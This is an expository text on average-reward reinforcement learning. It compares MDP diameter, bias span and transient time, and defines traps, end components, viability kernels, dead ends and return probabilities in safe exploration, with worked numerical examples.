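*Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an MDP may have several optimal policies with different spans. Suppose that in Version 2 the agent can either push the door, which works with probability 0.01, or pull it, which works with probability 0.001. Always pushing and always pulling both have a gain of 1 from either room, but their spans are 100 and 1,000. To make the span a property of the MDP, h* must be the bias of the optimal policy that has the best bias among them, here the one that pushes. Zurek and Chen ensure this by choosing a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

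### Why the span is at most the diameter

Like the previous section's argument that the optimal gain is constant, the bound relies on an agent in a poor state being able to travel to a better one. If no reward is negative, the agent loses at most the optimal gain g* on each step of the journey, so the better state can be worth at most g* times the length of the journey more than the poor one.

To turn this into a proof for a communicating MDP, we start from the optimality equation for the bias:

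g* + h*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h*(s′)]

An arbitrary action can't do better than the maximum, so for every action a

h*(s) ≥ r(s, a) − g* + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h*(s′)

Now let the agent travel from state i to state j by a policy that needs T steps on average. We apply the inequality at every step and add up. The biases of the states in between cancel, which leaves

h*(i) ≥ (expected reward on the way) − g*·T + h*(j)

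The expected reward on the way is at least 0, and so h*(j) − h*(i) ≤ g*·T. If we take j to be the state with the largest bias, i the state with the smallest, and the fastest policy from i to j, the left side is the span and T is at most D. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, g* is at most 1, and

sp(h*) ≤ g*·D ≤ D

Bartlett and Tewari prove the middle step differently, by comparing the best totals an agent can earn in n steps from i and from j as n grows. If rewards instead lie between a and b, the bound becomes (b − a)·D. The bound must scale with the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by a thousand multiplies the span by a thousand but leaves the diameter unchanged.

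Version 2 meets the bound exactly because the agent earns nothing on its way and would otherwise earn 1 per step. The chain from the first section, which keeps its state with probability 0.99 and earns 0 in one state and 1 in the other, has a gain of 1/2. Moving from either state to the other takes 100 steps on average, so g*·D is 50, and the chain's span is also 50.

The span and the diameter can also differ greatly. Bartlett and Tewari give an example with two states, where the first gives a reward of 1 − α per step and the second gives 1. Each time the agent tries to move from the first to the second, it succeeds with probability ε. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the span is α/ε = 0.1. The diameter is infinite because the agent can never go back to the first state, though an agent that knows the rewards would have no reason to.

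### Which journeys should count?

The diameter can be much larger than the span because it covers trips between every pair of states, including trips to useless states. Several variants count fewer trips or weight them differently.

Bartlett and Tewari's one-way diameter measures only the time needed to reach the state with the largest bias. It lies between the span and the ordinary diameter. In Version 1 the best state is B, and the one-way diameter is 1. In their own example it is 1/ε = 100, because the agent needs a hundred tries on average to reach the better state. The span is a thousand times smaller, since the agent loses only 0.001 per step while it waits.

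The goal-directed diameter counts only journeys to the goal, which is natural in tasks with a fixed goal, such as a robot that must be able to reach its charging station. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, describe it as the smallest expected number of steps to the goal, taken from the state where that number is largest. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it instead of the all-pairs diameter to bound a span. In one of that paper's examples, the goal-directed diameter is 2, although the agent can never return to one of the states after leaving it.

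*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) keeps all the journeys but includes rewards in the diameter. A long journey through high-reward states can then count for less than an equally long one through states with no reward.

Bartlett and Tewari also discuss two older variants that restrict the choice of policy. One takes the slowest journey under the worst policy, and the other under the best of the optimal policies. Both are infinite for the two rooms even if p = 1, because the worst policy stays put and the optimal policy never leaves the better room. These variants are too strict for judging whether an agent could get back, because they also count journeys that it chooses not to make.

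### A corridor and a combination lock

A finite diameter guarantees that the agent can eventually reach any state, but getting there can take a very long time. One example is a corridor of n steps where each attempt to step forward succeeds with probability 1/2 and a failure sends the agent back to the start. The agent can also return to the start from anywhere in one step, so the model is communicating.

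Let E_k be the expected time to get k steps down the corridor. The agent first needs E_{k−1} to get k − 1 steps along. It then makes one more attempt, and half the time it has to begin again:

E_k = E_{k−1} + 1 + ½·E_k, and so E_k = 2·E_{k−1} + 2

Since E_0 = 0, the times are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, with E_n = 2^(n+1) − 2. This is also the average number of coin tosses needed to get n heads in a row. For n = 20, E_n is 2,097,150, so at one attempt per second the agent would need about 24 days on average. For n = 40, it would need about 70,000 years, in a model with only 41 states.

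Suppose the agent can stay at the far end and earn 1 per step there, while all other steps earn nothing. The optimal gain is 1 from every state, and the span equals the diameter. For n = 20, an agent that runs for 10,000 steps has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the far end. Boone's lower bound on the agent's total reward is negative until it has run for more than two million steps. Whether a diameter or a span is large therefore depends on how much time the agent has left.

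If the agent earns 1 per step by staying at the start and nothing at the far end, the diameter is still 2,097,150. The span is 1, the reward lost during the single step back. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) also notes that hard-to-reach states can make the diameter large, and the diameter does not depend on whether those states are worth reaching.

The diameter can also be misleadingly small. For example, a lock has two buttons and a code of 20 presses. The right button moves the agent one place further, and the wrong button sends it back to the start. Once the lock is open, pressing either button resets it. The diameter is 20, because the fastest policy for opening the lock enters the correct code. An agent that presses buttons at random is in the same situation as the agent in the corridor and needs 2,097,150 presses on average to open the lock.

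The difference arises because the definition takes the minimum over policies, which selects the best policy for each journey even if the agent has no way of knowing it. Knowledge doesn't help in the corridor, where the only way forward fails half the time, but the difficulty of getting past the lock depends entirely on whether the agent knows the code.

An agent that doesn't know the code but can see how far it has got can do better than pressing at random by working out the code one place at a time. Each wrong guess takes one press plus the presses needed to get back to the same place, so even if all 20 first guesses are wrong, the agent opens the lock after 230 presses. (If it can't see its progress, the state is hidden and the problem is a different one.) So even for an agent that observes everything, the diameter measures travel time when the transitions are already known, and learning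 them takes extra time.

### Estimating the diameter and the span

An agent that doesn't know the model can't compute either number. The span is harder to estimate because a tiny change in the rewards can change which state is best.

Suppose staying in B earns 0.5, staying in A earns R, and p is still 0.01. If R is 0.49, the optimal policy is to stay in B, and an agent in A loses 0.5 by crossing, so the span is 0.5. If R is 0.51, the optimal policy is to stay in A. An agent in B has to try the door about 100 times to get there, earning nothing instead of 0.51 each time, so the span is 51. The diameter is 100 in both cases.

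Tuynman and colleagues use a similar model with three states and two actions, in which the span jumps from 1/2 to about R/p as R passes 1/2. They conclude that no function of the number of states, the number of actions and the span can limit how many samples an algorithm needs, even with a simulator, to find a tight upper bound on the span. The diameter D is easier to estimate. In a communicating MDP, an algorithm with a simulator can, with high probability, find a number between D and 4D using a number of samples that grows roughly as D².

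The jump also limits what we can infer from a large span about a real agent. With R = 0.51, an agent in B gives up 0.5 per step for 100 steps to get through the door and gains only 0.01 per step afterwards, so it needs 5,000 further steps to make up the loss. An agent that will run for 1,000 steps should stay in B, even though its bias there is 51 lower than in A.

A small span doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Tuynman and colleagues prove that without a simulator, no algorithm can always find a good policy in a number of steps polynomial in the span. Version 1 suggests why. Its span is only 1, but an agent in B can check what its actions do in A only after getting back there, which takes 100 tries on average when p = 0.01.

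### When some states cannot be reached

The diameter is infinite if any state can't be reached from some other state. This happens when p = 0, because the agent can't return from B. It also happens if we add the entrance hall from the previous section to the two rooms, even though the agent loses nothing by being unable to return to the hall.

Fruit and colleagues handle the second case by restricting the diameter to the communicating part of a weakly communicating MDP:

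D^C = max over s ≠ s′ in the communicating part of the shortest expected time from s to s′

With the hall added, D^C is still 1/p. For other MDPs, the maximum is over the states reachable from the start, again assuming that the agent can return there.

Leaving out the transient states causes a problem for the machine that must break, though not for an entrance hall. The machine's communicating part is the broken state alone, so there are no other states to travel between and D^C is 0. The span, however, is 1,000, the machine's expected life under gentle use.

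Zurek and Chen use the transient time, which they write as B (unrelated to room B). Under every deterministic stationary policy and from every starting state, the agent takes at most B steps on average to reach a state that is recurrent under that policy, and B is the smallest number for which this holds. Both the transient time and the span are finite in every finite MDP, even where the diameter is infinite.

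The transient time was introduced because the span alone can miss the hard part of a multichain problem. Consider a waiting room that pays 0.5 per step and has two levers. Each pull has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the agent permanently to another room, which pays either 1 or 0 per step. The first lever makes the two destinations equally likely, and the second makes the bad one slightly more likely. Under the first lever, the agent's gain from the waiting room is 0.5, and it earns exactly 0.5 per step while it waits. Its bias is therefore 0 in all three rooms, and the span is 0. Yet the choice of lever still affects where the agent is likely to end up. To find out which lever is better, a learner has to observe many departures, and each takes 1,000 pulls on average, so the transient time is 1,000.

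The transient time is the time until the agent settles into a recurrent class, whether good or bad, so it doesn't measure loss. It also includes policies that nobody would choose. In Version 1 with p = 0.01 it is 100, because an agent might foolishly leave B to stay in A. At p = 0 it is 1, because the agent settles after a single crossing.

| Model | Diameter | Diameter of communicating part | Span | Transient time |
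|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, p = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Version 2, p = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Version 2 with entrance hall, p = 0.01 | infinite | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine that must break | infinite | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Waiting room with two levers | infinite | not defined | 0 | 1,000 |

The measures agree in some larger models too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) constructs a family of MDPs from many connected components. Entering or leaving a component takes about D steps, and moving between components takes far fewer. The diameter, the transient time and the span are then all of order D, so a lower bound on the number of samples in terms of one of them also holds in terms of the others.

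The ordinary diameter allows a different policy for each pair of start and target states. Under a fixed policy with several recurrent classes, an agent in one class never reaches the others. Boone uses a separate policy diameter for such policies, and a worst diameter that is at least as large as the ordinary one.

The mixing time of a policy is the number of steps after which the probabilities of being in each state are close to their long-run values, wherever the agent started. It measures how fast the starting state stops mattering, not how fast the agent can reach a chosen state. If the agent can't stay put and p = 1, it alternates between the two rooms forever, so the diameter is 1 but the mixing time is infinite.

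Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a measure for agents that discount future rewards. Let V(s, θ) be the best discounted value from state s with discount factor θ, scaled so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. Her measure is the steepest rate at which this value changes as θ varies between the agent's own discount factor γ and 1:

t(γ) = max over s of sup over θ in (γ, 1) of |dV(s, θ)/dθ|

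A long journey to a good state makes the value sensitive to the discount factor, because an impatient agent cares more about the delay. In Version 2 the value of A is always 1, and the value of B is

V(B, θ) = θp / (1 − θ(1 − p))

The slope of this function rises towards 1/p as θ approaches 1, so t(γ) = 1/p. In Version 1 the value of A is θ, which has slope 1, so t(γ) = 1. In both versions the measure equals the span, which fits Kosoy's remark that the two are closely related.

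She interprets the measure as the value lost through an error that isn't fatal. On the same scale, this loss is at most about (1 − γ)·t(γ). With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, this estimate is 0.1, and the actual difference in value between the rooms of Version 2 is 0.091. If p = 0, the value of B is 0 for every θ, so all the slopes and the measure are 0, even though the agent now loses everything by crossing to B.

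## When is an absorbing state a trap?

A trap is a state or region that permanently lowers the best achievable long-run value once the agent has entered it. In the two-room example, if the door in room B never opens (p = 0), room B is absorbing in both versions. It is a trap only in Version 2, where the reward is in A and entering B therefore lowers the best long-run average. The door works the same way in both versions, so identifying the trap requires knowing the rewards.

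An absorbing state can be the goal rather than a trap, as in the shortest-path problems mentioned earlier. In a model of a delivery van, "parked at the depot" and "wrecked" can have identical transitions, with each state leading only back to itself.

### Traps without absorbing states

Suppose that crossing from room A leads into a building with a hundred rooms instead of one. The agent can walk from any room in the building to any other, and the best room gives a reward of 0.3 per step, but there is no way back to A. The building is a closed set with no absorbing state. An agent that started there would be in a communicating MDP with a finite diameter and could undo any move. But the whole building is a trap for an agent that came from room A, because that agent could have received 1 per step and can now receive at most 0.3.

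*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off its table. The paper calls this an irreversible state, one the robot cannot leave without outside help. The arm can still move as freely as before, but if the model's states record where the object is, all the states with the object on the floor form a closed region. That region is a trap if the task requires the object.

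When every action has a single certain outcome, the best long-run value can never rise along the agent's path. If moving from one state to another could raise it, the agent could have planned that move in advance, and the first state would already have had the higher value. (When outcomes are random, luck can raise it.)

### End components

To find traps larger than one state, we need to know where an agent can settle. Researchers in verification, who prove that systems meet their specifications, use the term "end component" for a region where an agent can choose to remain forever. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) defines it as a set of states together with a set of permitted actions, such that:

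- no permitted action can lead out of the set, and
- by using only permitted actions, the agent can get from every state in the set to every other.

In the two-room example with p = 0, room A with the action "stay" is an end component, and so is room B with both of its actions. The agent can leave A but not B, so an end component is not necessarily a trap. If p > 0, the two rooms with all their actions form one larger end component. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it, and *INTERLEAVE* (2025) notes that every MDP has a unique set of maximal end components.

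The condition on actions distinguishes an end component from a strongly connected component, which is a set of states with paths between them. As *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017) explains, a strongly connected component does not restrict actions, so the agent may end up outside it. The working state of the machine that must break is not an end component, because no action is sure to keep the machine working, but it becomes one when the off switch is added.

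End components matter here because, whatever policy the agent follows, it eventually remains inside a single maximal one with probability 1. Its long-run average depends only on which one that is and on what it does there. Let v(M) be the best average reward the agent can earn by staying in the maximal end component M. The optimal gain is then

g*(s) = max over π of Σ_M P_π(the agent ends up in M | start in s) · v(M)

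In Version 2 with p = 0, v is 1 for {A} and 0 for {B}, and an agent in A chooses between them.

All states in the same end component have the same optimal gain, because the agent can travel between any two of them with probability 1. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports that the best probability of reaching a target is also the same from every state in an end component. An agent therefore cannot lose long-run value while it keeps to the permitted actions of an end component. It can lose value permanently only by taking an action that might leave the component, or by acting from a state that belongs to no end component.

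### Actions that preserve long-run value

Kosoy defines traps through the actions that avoid them. Her definition starts from V(s, γ), the best discounted value from state s, on the same scale as in the previous section. The value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, γ)

The next step is to let the discount factor γ go to 1, so that the agent becomes ever more patient:

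V⁰(s) = lim (γ → 1) of V(s, γ) and Q⁰(s, a) = lim (γ → 1) of Q(s, a, γ)

Both limits exist in a finite MDP, and V⁰(s) equals the optimal gain g*(s). The set of value-preserving actions in s is then

A⁰(s) = the actions a with the largest Q⁰(s, a)

For an agent in room A of Version 2, staying is worth 1 at every discount factor. The value of crossing depends on p:

| Discount factor γ | Crossing, p = 0.01 | Crossing, p = 0 |
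|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0 |
| limit | 1 | 0 |

With p = 0.01, the agent needs a hundred tries on average to get back. That delay matters little when γ is close enough to 1, so crossing preserves value. With p = 0, the agent can never get back, so only staying preserves value. The definition takes the limit as γ → 1 because at γ = 0.9 crossing looks almost equally bad in both cases.

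The immediate reward has weight 1 − γ, which vanishes in the limit. An action therefore preserves value exactly when the expected optimal gain after it equals the optimal gain before it:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · g*(s′) = g*(s)

An agent can meet this condition at every step and still achieve nothing. In Version 1 with p = 0, an agent in A should cross to B, but staying in A for one more step does not reduce its long-run value, since it can still cross afterwards. Staying is value-preserving every time, yet an agent that stays forever earns 0. Kosoy therefore defines a smaller set, A*(s), of actions that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In room A of Version 1, this set contains only crossing.

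She uses both sets to define when an adviser is good enough for a learner to rely on. The adviser must never take an action outside A⁰, and must take an action in A* with at least some minimum probability. The first requirement alone may offer no guidance. In a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice between slot machines with no lasting consequences, every action preserves long-run value, so an adviser that always picked the worst machine would meet the first requirement.

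### What the agent could have had

Kosoy also informally defines a trap as a state that forces a linear lower bound on regret once the agent reaches it, meaning that regret must grow at least in proportion to time. An agent that crosses on its tenth step in Version 2 with p = 0 earns 9 in total, so its regret is 991 after 1,000 steps and 999,991 after a million. With p = 0.01, an agent that crosses once and then returns has an average regret of about 101, however long it continues. An agent that stays in room A forever in Version 1 also has linear regret, but only because it keeps choosing badly, so room A is not a trap under this definition.

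Under this definition, whether a state is a trap depends on where the agent started. If the agent starts in room B of Version 2 with p = 0, no policy could have earned anything, so the agent's regret is 0 and B is not a trap for it.

The two definitions differ when one trap leads to another. Suppose three rooms in a row give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 per step, and the doors between them open only toward the worse room. For an agent that starts in the first room, entering either of the others makes regret linear. Knowing only that regret is linear gives the agent no reason to stop in the middle room, although going on to the last one would reduce its reward by another 0.6 per step. Kosoy defines value-preserving actions separately for each state, so they do distinguish stopping in the middle room from going on. Only staying preserves value in the middle room, while every action preserves it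 in the last room because there is no reward left to lose.

A state can also be disastrous without being a trap in either sense, because the agent had no lasting value to lose. The machine that must break has a best long-run average of 0 even while it works. Running it at full speed instead of gently loses 900 steps of income on average, but this loss does not grow with time. If we add the off switch and let a working machine earn 0.1 per step on standby, the operator can earn 0.1 per step forever, and a breakdown becomes a trap. Even running the machine gently then no longer preserves value, because it has a small chance of breaking.

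Some measures of regret compare an agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent itself visits, which leaves out the reward the agent could have received elsewhere. Under such a measure, an agent in room B in Version 2 with p = 0 has no further regret, because the reference policy would do no better there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes these measures but instead runs the reference policy separately from the same starting state. The reference policy then stays in A, and the agent's regret grows with every step.

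Kosoy raises a similar objection to episodic learning when performance is measured with earlier mistakes taken as given. An agent that has entered a trap can then still count as a successful learner. She adds that algorithms that do well on this measure across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

### The point of no return

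The moment at which an agent enters a trap can come well before any visible damage. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 · 8) = 25 metres

At 24 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and the driver can still brake or accelerate, but a crash is certain. Even under full braking, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s. If a crash ends all future reward, the best long-run value falls to zero when the car passes the 25-metre mark at its approach speed, before it reaches the wall. The trap consists of the wreck and all the states from which the car can no longer stop in time.

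*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes this boundary with the viability kernel. The modeller picks a set of failure states. The kernel is the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent always has an action that keeps it in the set. In a finite model, the deletion procedure from the second section finds the kernel if we start it from the failure states.

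One example is a hovering spaceship with five states, where gravity gets stronger near the ground and state 5 is a crash. From state 4, no amount of thrust can prevent a crash. State 3 is in the viability kernel because one action keeps the ship there, though it can never get back to states 1 or 2. Whether state 3 is a trap depends on whether the ship could have earned more reward in states 1 or 2, and the viability kernel doesn't take rewards into account.

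Heim and colleagues also count the actions in each state that keep the agent in the kernel. Suppose the driver chooses every tenth of a second between braking hard and holding the speed. At 30 metres, both actions are viable. At 26 metres, holding the speed takes the car to 24 metres, so only braking is viable. The count falls as the car approaches the point of no return, which gives a warning that merely dividing states into viable and unviable does not.

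The kernel does not distinguish among states from which failure is unavoidable. Braking at 24 metres reduces the speed of impact from 20 m/s to 4 m/s, which may decide whether the driver survives. But if the failure set includes all crashes, no action at 24 metres is viable, including braking. The value-preserving set has the same limitation if every crash reduces future reward to zero. The model must treat mild and severe crashes differently to give the driver a reason to brake.

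A time limit can also hide the point of no return. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a state unviable if failure within a finite horizon is unavoidable with high probability. With a horizon of one second, the car at 24 metres would still count as viable, because it can delay the crash for two seconds.

### Fatal transitions and supercritical states

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, define failure by a reward threshold instead of a list of states. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below the threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens, and critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that can lead to a fatal transition or a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The car is in a supercritical state at 24 metres, a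 critical one at 26 and a safe one at 30. (Baumann and colleagues use "fatal states" for absorbing failures such as a destroyed robot, whereas Hans and colleagues apply "fatal" only to transitions and actions.)

They tested their method on a simulated gas turbine, which produces more power with more fuel but can develop a damaging hum. The fuel level ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. At each step the hum is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, but it never falls below a small minimum. A reward below −1 counts as fatal.

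Consider a turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3. By their formula, reaching this state earns about 2.9, two and a half times the average reward of the best policy. If the operator now cuts the fuel as fast as possible, the turbine does the following:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.2 | −3.6 |

Every other sequence of actions makes the humming worse and leads to a fatal transition within three steps. The initial state was therefore supercritical, even though its reward was excellent. Hans and colleagues note that many of the turbine's states look safe in this way, so a learner that judges danger by its current reward would notice the problem too late.

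### Dead ends

Planning research defines hopeless states by whether a goal can be reached, instead of by a failure. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, 2012) write P*(s) for the highest probability of reaching a goal from state s under any policy, and call s a dead end if P*(s) = 0. The usual theory excludes dead ends by assuming that some policy is certain to reach a goal from every state. This assumption rules out problems such as a plane that might crash if it flies into a storm, or a robot in a building with stairs. They add that dead ends can be hard to identify when they have actions that lead to other states, as the rooms in the hundred-room building do.

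A dead end need not involve failure. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot with obstacles between it and its target. The robot can stay upright forever, so it is in the viability kernel, but it can never complete its task.

Kolobov and colleagues distinguish between problems where the agent can be sure of avoiding dead ends from its starting state and problems where it can't. When it can't, the modeller must decide how bad a dead end is. If the dead end is missing a concert, it costs the price of the ticket, so a traveller may reasonably choose a cheap flight with a risky connection over a private jet. On an expedition to Everest, the dead end is death, and its cost may be infinite. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use the cost of the successful journeys only to break ties.

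With a finite penalty D, they let the agent pay D and stop whenever the expected cost of carrying on reaches D. This is equivalent to adding an action that leads straight to the goal at a cost of D, so the new model has no dead ends. The expensive exits in the first section use the same device, and the agent's behavior depends on the size of D. In one of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while a safe one costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The expected costs are equal at D = 4. With a smaller penalty, the optimal policy takes the risky action, which costs 2 less than the safe one but has an even chance of never reaching the goal.

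In the delivery van example, the same state can fit one of these terms but not another. Suppose the van earns nothing until it is parked at the depot and 1 per step forever after that, and a wreck is the only failure. The van starts on the open road and can reach the depot from there with certainty.

| Where the van is | Absorbing | Dead end | Outside the viability kernel | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
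| Parked at the depot | yes | no | no | no |
| Driving around a yard with no exit | no | yes | no | yes |
| 24 metres from a wall at 20 m/s | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrecked | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Past a one-way gate, with only a bridge that holds half the time between it and the depot | no | no | no | yes |

With these rewards, the best long-run average equals the best probability of reaching the depot, which falls permanently from 1 to 0.5 when the van passes the gate. The van may still reach the depot, and it can avoid a wreck forever by staying off the bridge. Dead ends and viability describe only total loss, so neither covers this partial loss.

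### Why trying an action does not reveal a trap in time

Every definition so far assumes that the modeller knows the transitions. A learner that doesn't know them can't find out safely by trial. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first choice, and afterwards it can't use what it has learned. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability q. Over T steps it loses (1 − q)(T − 1) on average in one environment and q(T − 1) in the other. These losses add up to T − 1, so every algorithm loses at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two. Avoiding untried actions doesn't help, because the untried action may be the one that leads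 to Heaven. Even access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut et al. (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, without further assumptions, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a rate that never falls to zero or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

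## What changes when outcomes are random?

When every action has a single certain outcome, an agent that can return to a state can plan a route that is sure to get there in fewer steps than the model has states. With random outcomes, "can return" may mean that the agent returns with positive probability, with probability 1, or in a finite number of steps on average. A finite average return time implies certain return, and certain return implies possible return, but each reverse implication fails in some models.

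### Repeated attempts in a finite model

In a finite communicating MDP, all three meanings coincide because an agent that fails can always try again. Suppose there are N states and the agent wants to reach state j. In every other state, some action has a positive probability of taking the agent one arrow closer to j. From any starting state, an agent that always chooses such an action has a positive probability of reaching j within N − 1 steps. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities over all starting states.

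If the agent has not arrived after N − 1 steps, it again has a probability of at least q of arriving within the next N − 1, whatever state it is in. The probability that k such attempts all fail is therefore at most (1 − q)^k. This shrinks to zero as k grows, so the agent arrives with probability 1. It needs at most 1/q attempts on average, so the expected time is at most (N − 1)/q steps.

The argument needs both assumptions. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest probability q, because the probabilities can be positive but arbitrarily close to zero. If the model isn't communicating, the agent may be unable to try again after one failure, as when it jumped over a pit in the second section.

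The bound can be far above the true value. In the 20-step corridor from the section on diameter, q is 1/1,048,576 and the bound is about 21 million steps, ten times the actual average.

The same reasoning applies to a Markov chain once we fix a policy. Lancaster University's *Markov chains* gives the average time between visits to a recurrent state as 1 divided by the long-run fraction of time the chain spends there. In the two-room example with p = 0.01, an agent that always crosses from A and always tries to return from B spends 1/101 of its time in A. It therefore returns to A every 101 steps on average, with one step to cross and an average of 100 to get back through the door.

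### Getting lost among infinitely many states

Chua (2015), in *Part IB Markov Chains*, explains how infinite models differ from finite ones by treating probability as something that flows between states. In an infinite model, probability can keep flowing to further states, so that the chance of being in any given state tends to zero. This can't happen in a finite model, because all the probability stays among a finite number of states.

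Take a walker on the integers who wants to get back to 0. At each step the walker moves one place outward with probability u and one place inward with probability 1 − u. (A queue with no maximum length behaves in much the same way, with arrivals as outward steps.) Let h be the probability of ever reaching 0 from one place away. The walker either steps inward and arrives, or steps outward and must then come back two places, which has probability h². So

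h = (1 − u) + u·h²

For a fair walk, with u = 0.5, the only solution is h = 1, and the walker is certain to return. The expected time m from one place away would have to satisfy

m = 1 + ½·0 + ½·2m = 1 + m

A walker who starts at 0 has an infinite expected time to return, because the probability of a long absence falls too slowly as the absence gets longer. The probability that the walker has not yet returned is about 8% after 100 steps, 0.8% after 10,000 steps and 0.08% after a million steps, so it falls only tenfold each time the number of steps grows a hundredfold.

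Chua instead proves that return is certain by counting visits to the start. The probability of being back at the start after 2n steps is about 1/√(πn), and these probabilities add up to infinity, which happens only if return is certain. The result also holds for a fair walk on a two-dimensional grid, but in three or more dimensions the walker may never come back.

If u = 0.6, the equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because the probability of returning within n steps starts at zero and never rises above 2/3. From ten places away, the probability of return is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%.

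| Probability of stepping outward | Probability of return from one place away | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 5 steps |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | infinite |

All three walks allow the same transitions, so a test that only checks which transitions are possible can't distinguish them. Return times can't distinguish u = 0.4 from u = 0.6 either, because among walkers who come back they have the same distribution in both cases, with a mean of 5 steps. The difference appears only when the walkers who never come back are counted too.

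Even with u = 0.4, the expected time is 5 steps per place of distance, so no single bound covers every starting point and the diameter is infinite.

Making the model finite guarantees that the walker returns, but doesn't make the return any quicker in practice. Suppose a wall 50 places from 0 stops the walker with u = 0.6 from drifting further. The proof by repeated attempts now applies, so the walker always gets back to 0, but starting from one place away, this takes about 3.2 billion steps on average.

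### A small risk on every trip

So far randomness has affected how an agent gets back, but it also affects whether the agent enters an absorbing state. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The robot therefore earns 90 points for each direct trip it survives and 80 for each safe one.

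If it always takes the fast route and earns nothing on the trip that destroys it, its expected total after n trips is

90·(0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910·(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Trips | Probability of surviving, fast route | Expected total, fast route | Total, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

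The safe route overtakes the fast route on trip 23, and the fast route's expected total never exceeds 8,910. This comparison is by number of trips, but a robot on the fast route completes two trips in the time one safe trip takes. If we compare the routes after equal numbers of time steps instead, the safe route catches up only after about 1,900 steps. The robot on the fast route has only a 15% chance of surviving that long.

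A robot that knows when it will retire can do better than either fixed choice. The fast route gains 9.1 points on the current trip but reduces expected later income by 1%, so it is worth taking only while expected later income is below 910 points. If the robot has more than eleven trips to make, it should take the safe route until eleven remain, then the fast route. With no retirement date, the future income from safe trips has no limit, so the robot should never take the fast route.

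A constant risk makes destruction certain in the long run, but a shrinking one may not. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1)², so 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on. The probability of surviving n steps is

(1 − 1/4)·(1 − 1/9)·…·(1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which approaches 1/2. If the risk shrinks only as 1/(t + 1), the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), and destruction is certain again. When every risk is below 1, an agent has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the risks add up to a finite number.

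Each trip on the fast route carries the same 1% risk, so if the robot takes that route infinitely often, it has no chance of surviving forever, however long it waits between trips. To have a chance, it must eventually stop taking the route, or the route must become safer over time. The route can't become safer in a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities.

### Returning with a chosen probability

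Most physical systems have some small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them, so requiring certain return would rule out almost everything they do. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the user choose a probability δ, called the safety level. The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o until a recall time T, when it is in state S_T. It then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

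E_β E_{s₀, π_o}[P_{S_T, π_r}(the agent reaches s₀)] ≥ δ

Here β is the agent's belief about the transition probabilities, and E_β averages over the models it considers possible. The recall time T can be fixed or random. For a helicopter learning to fly, T might be the moment when fuel runs low, and δ is the probability that it can still land safely.

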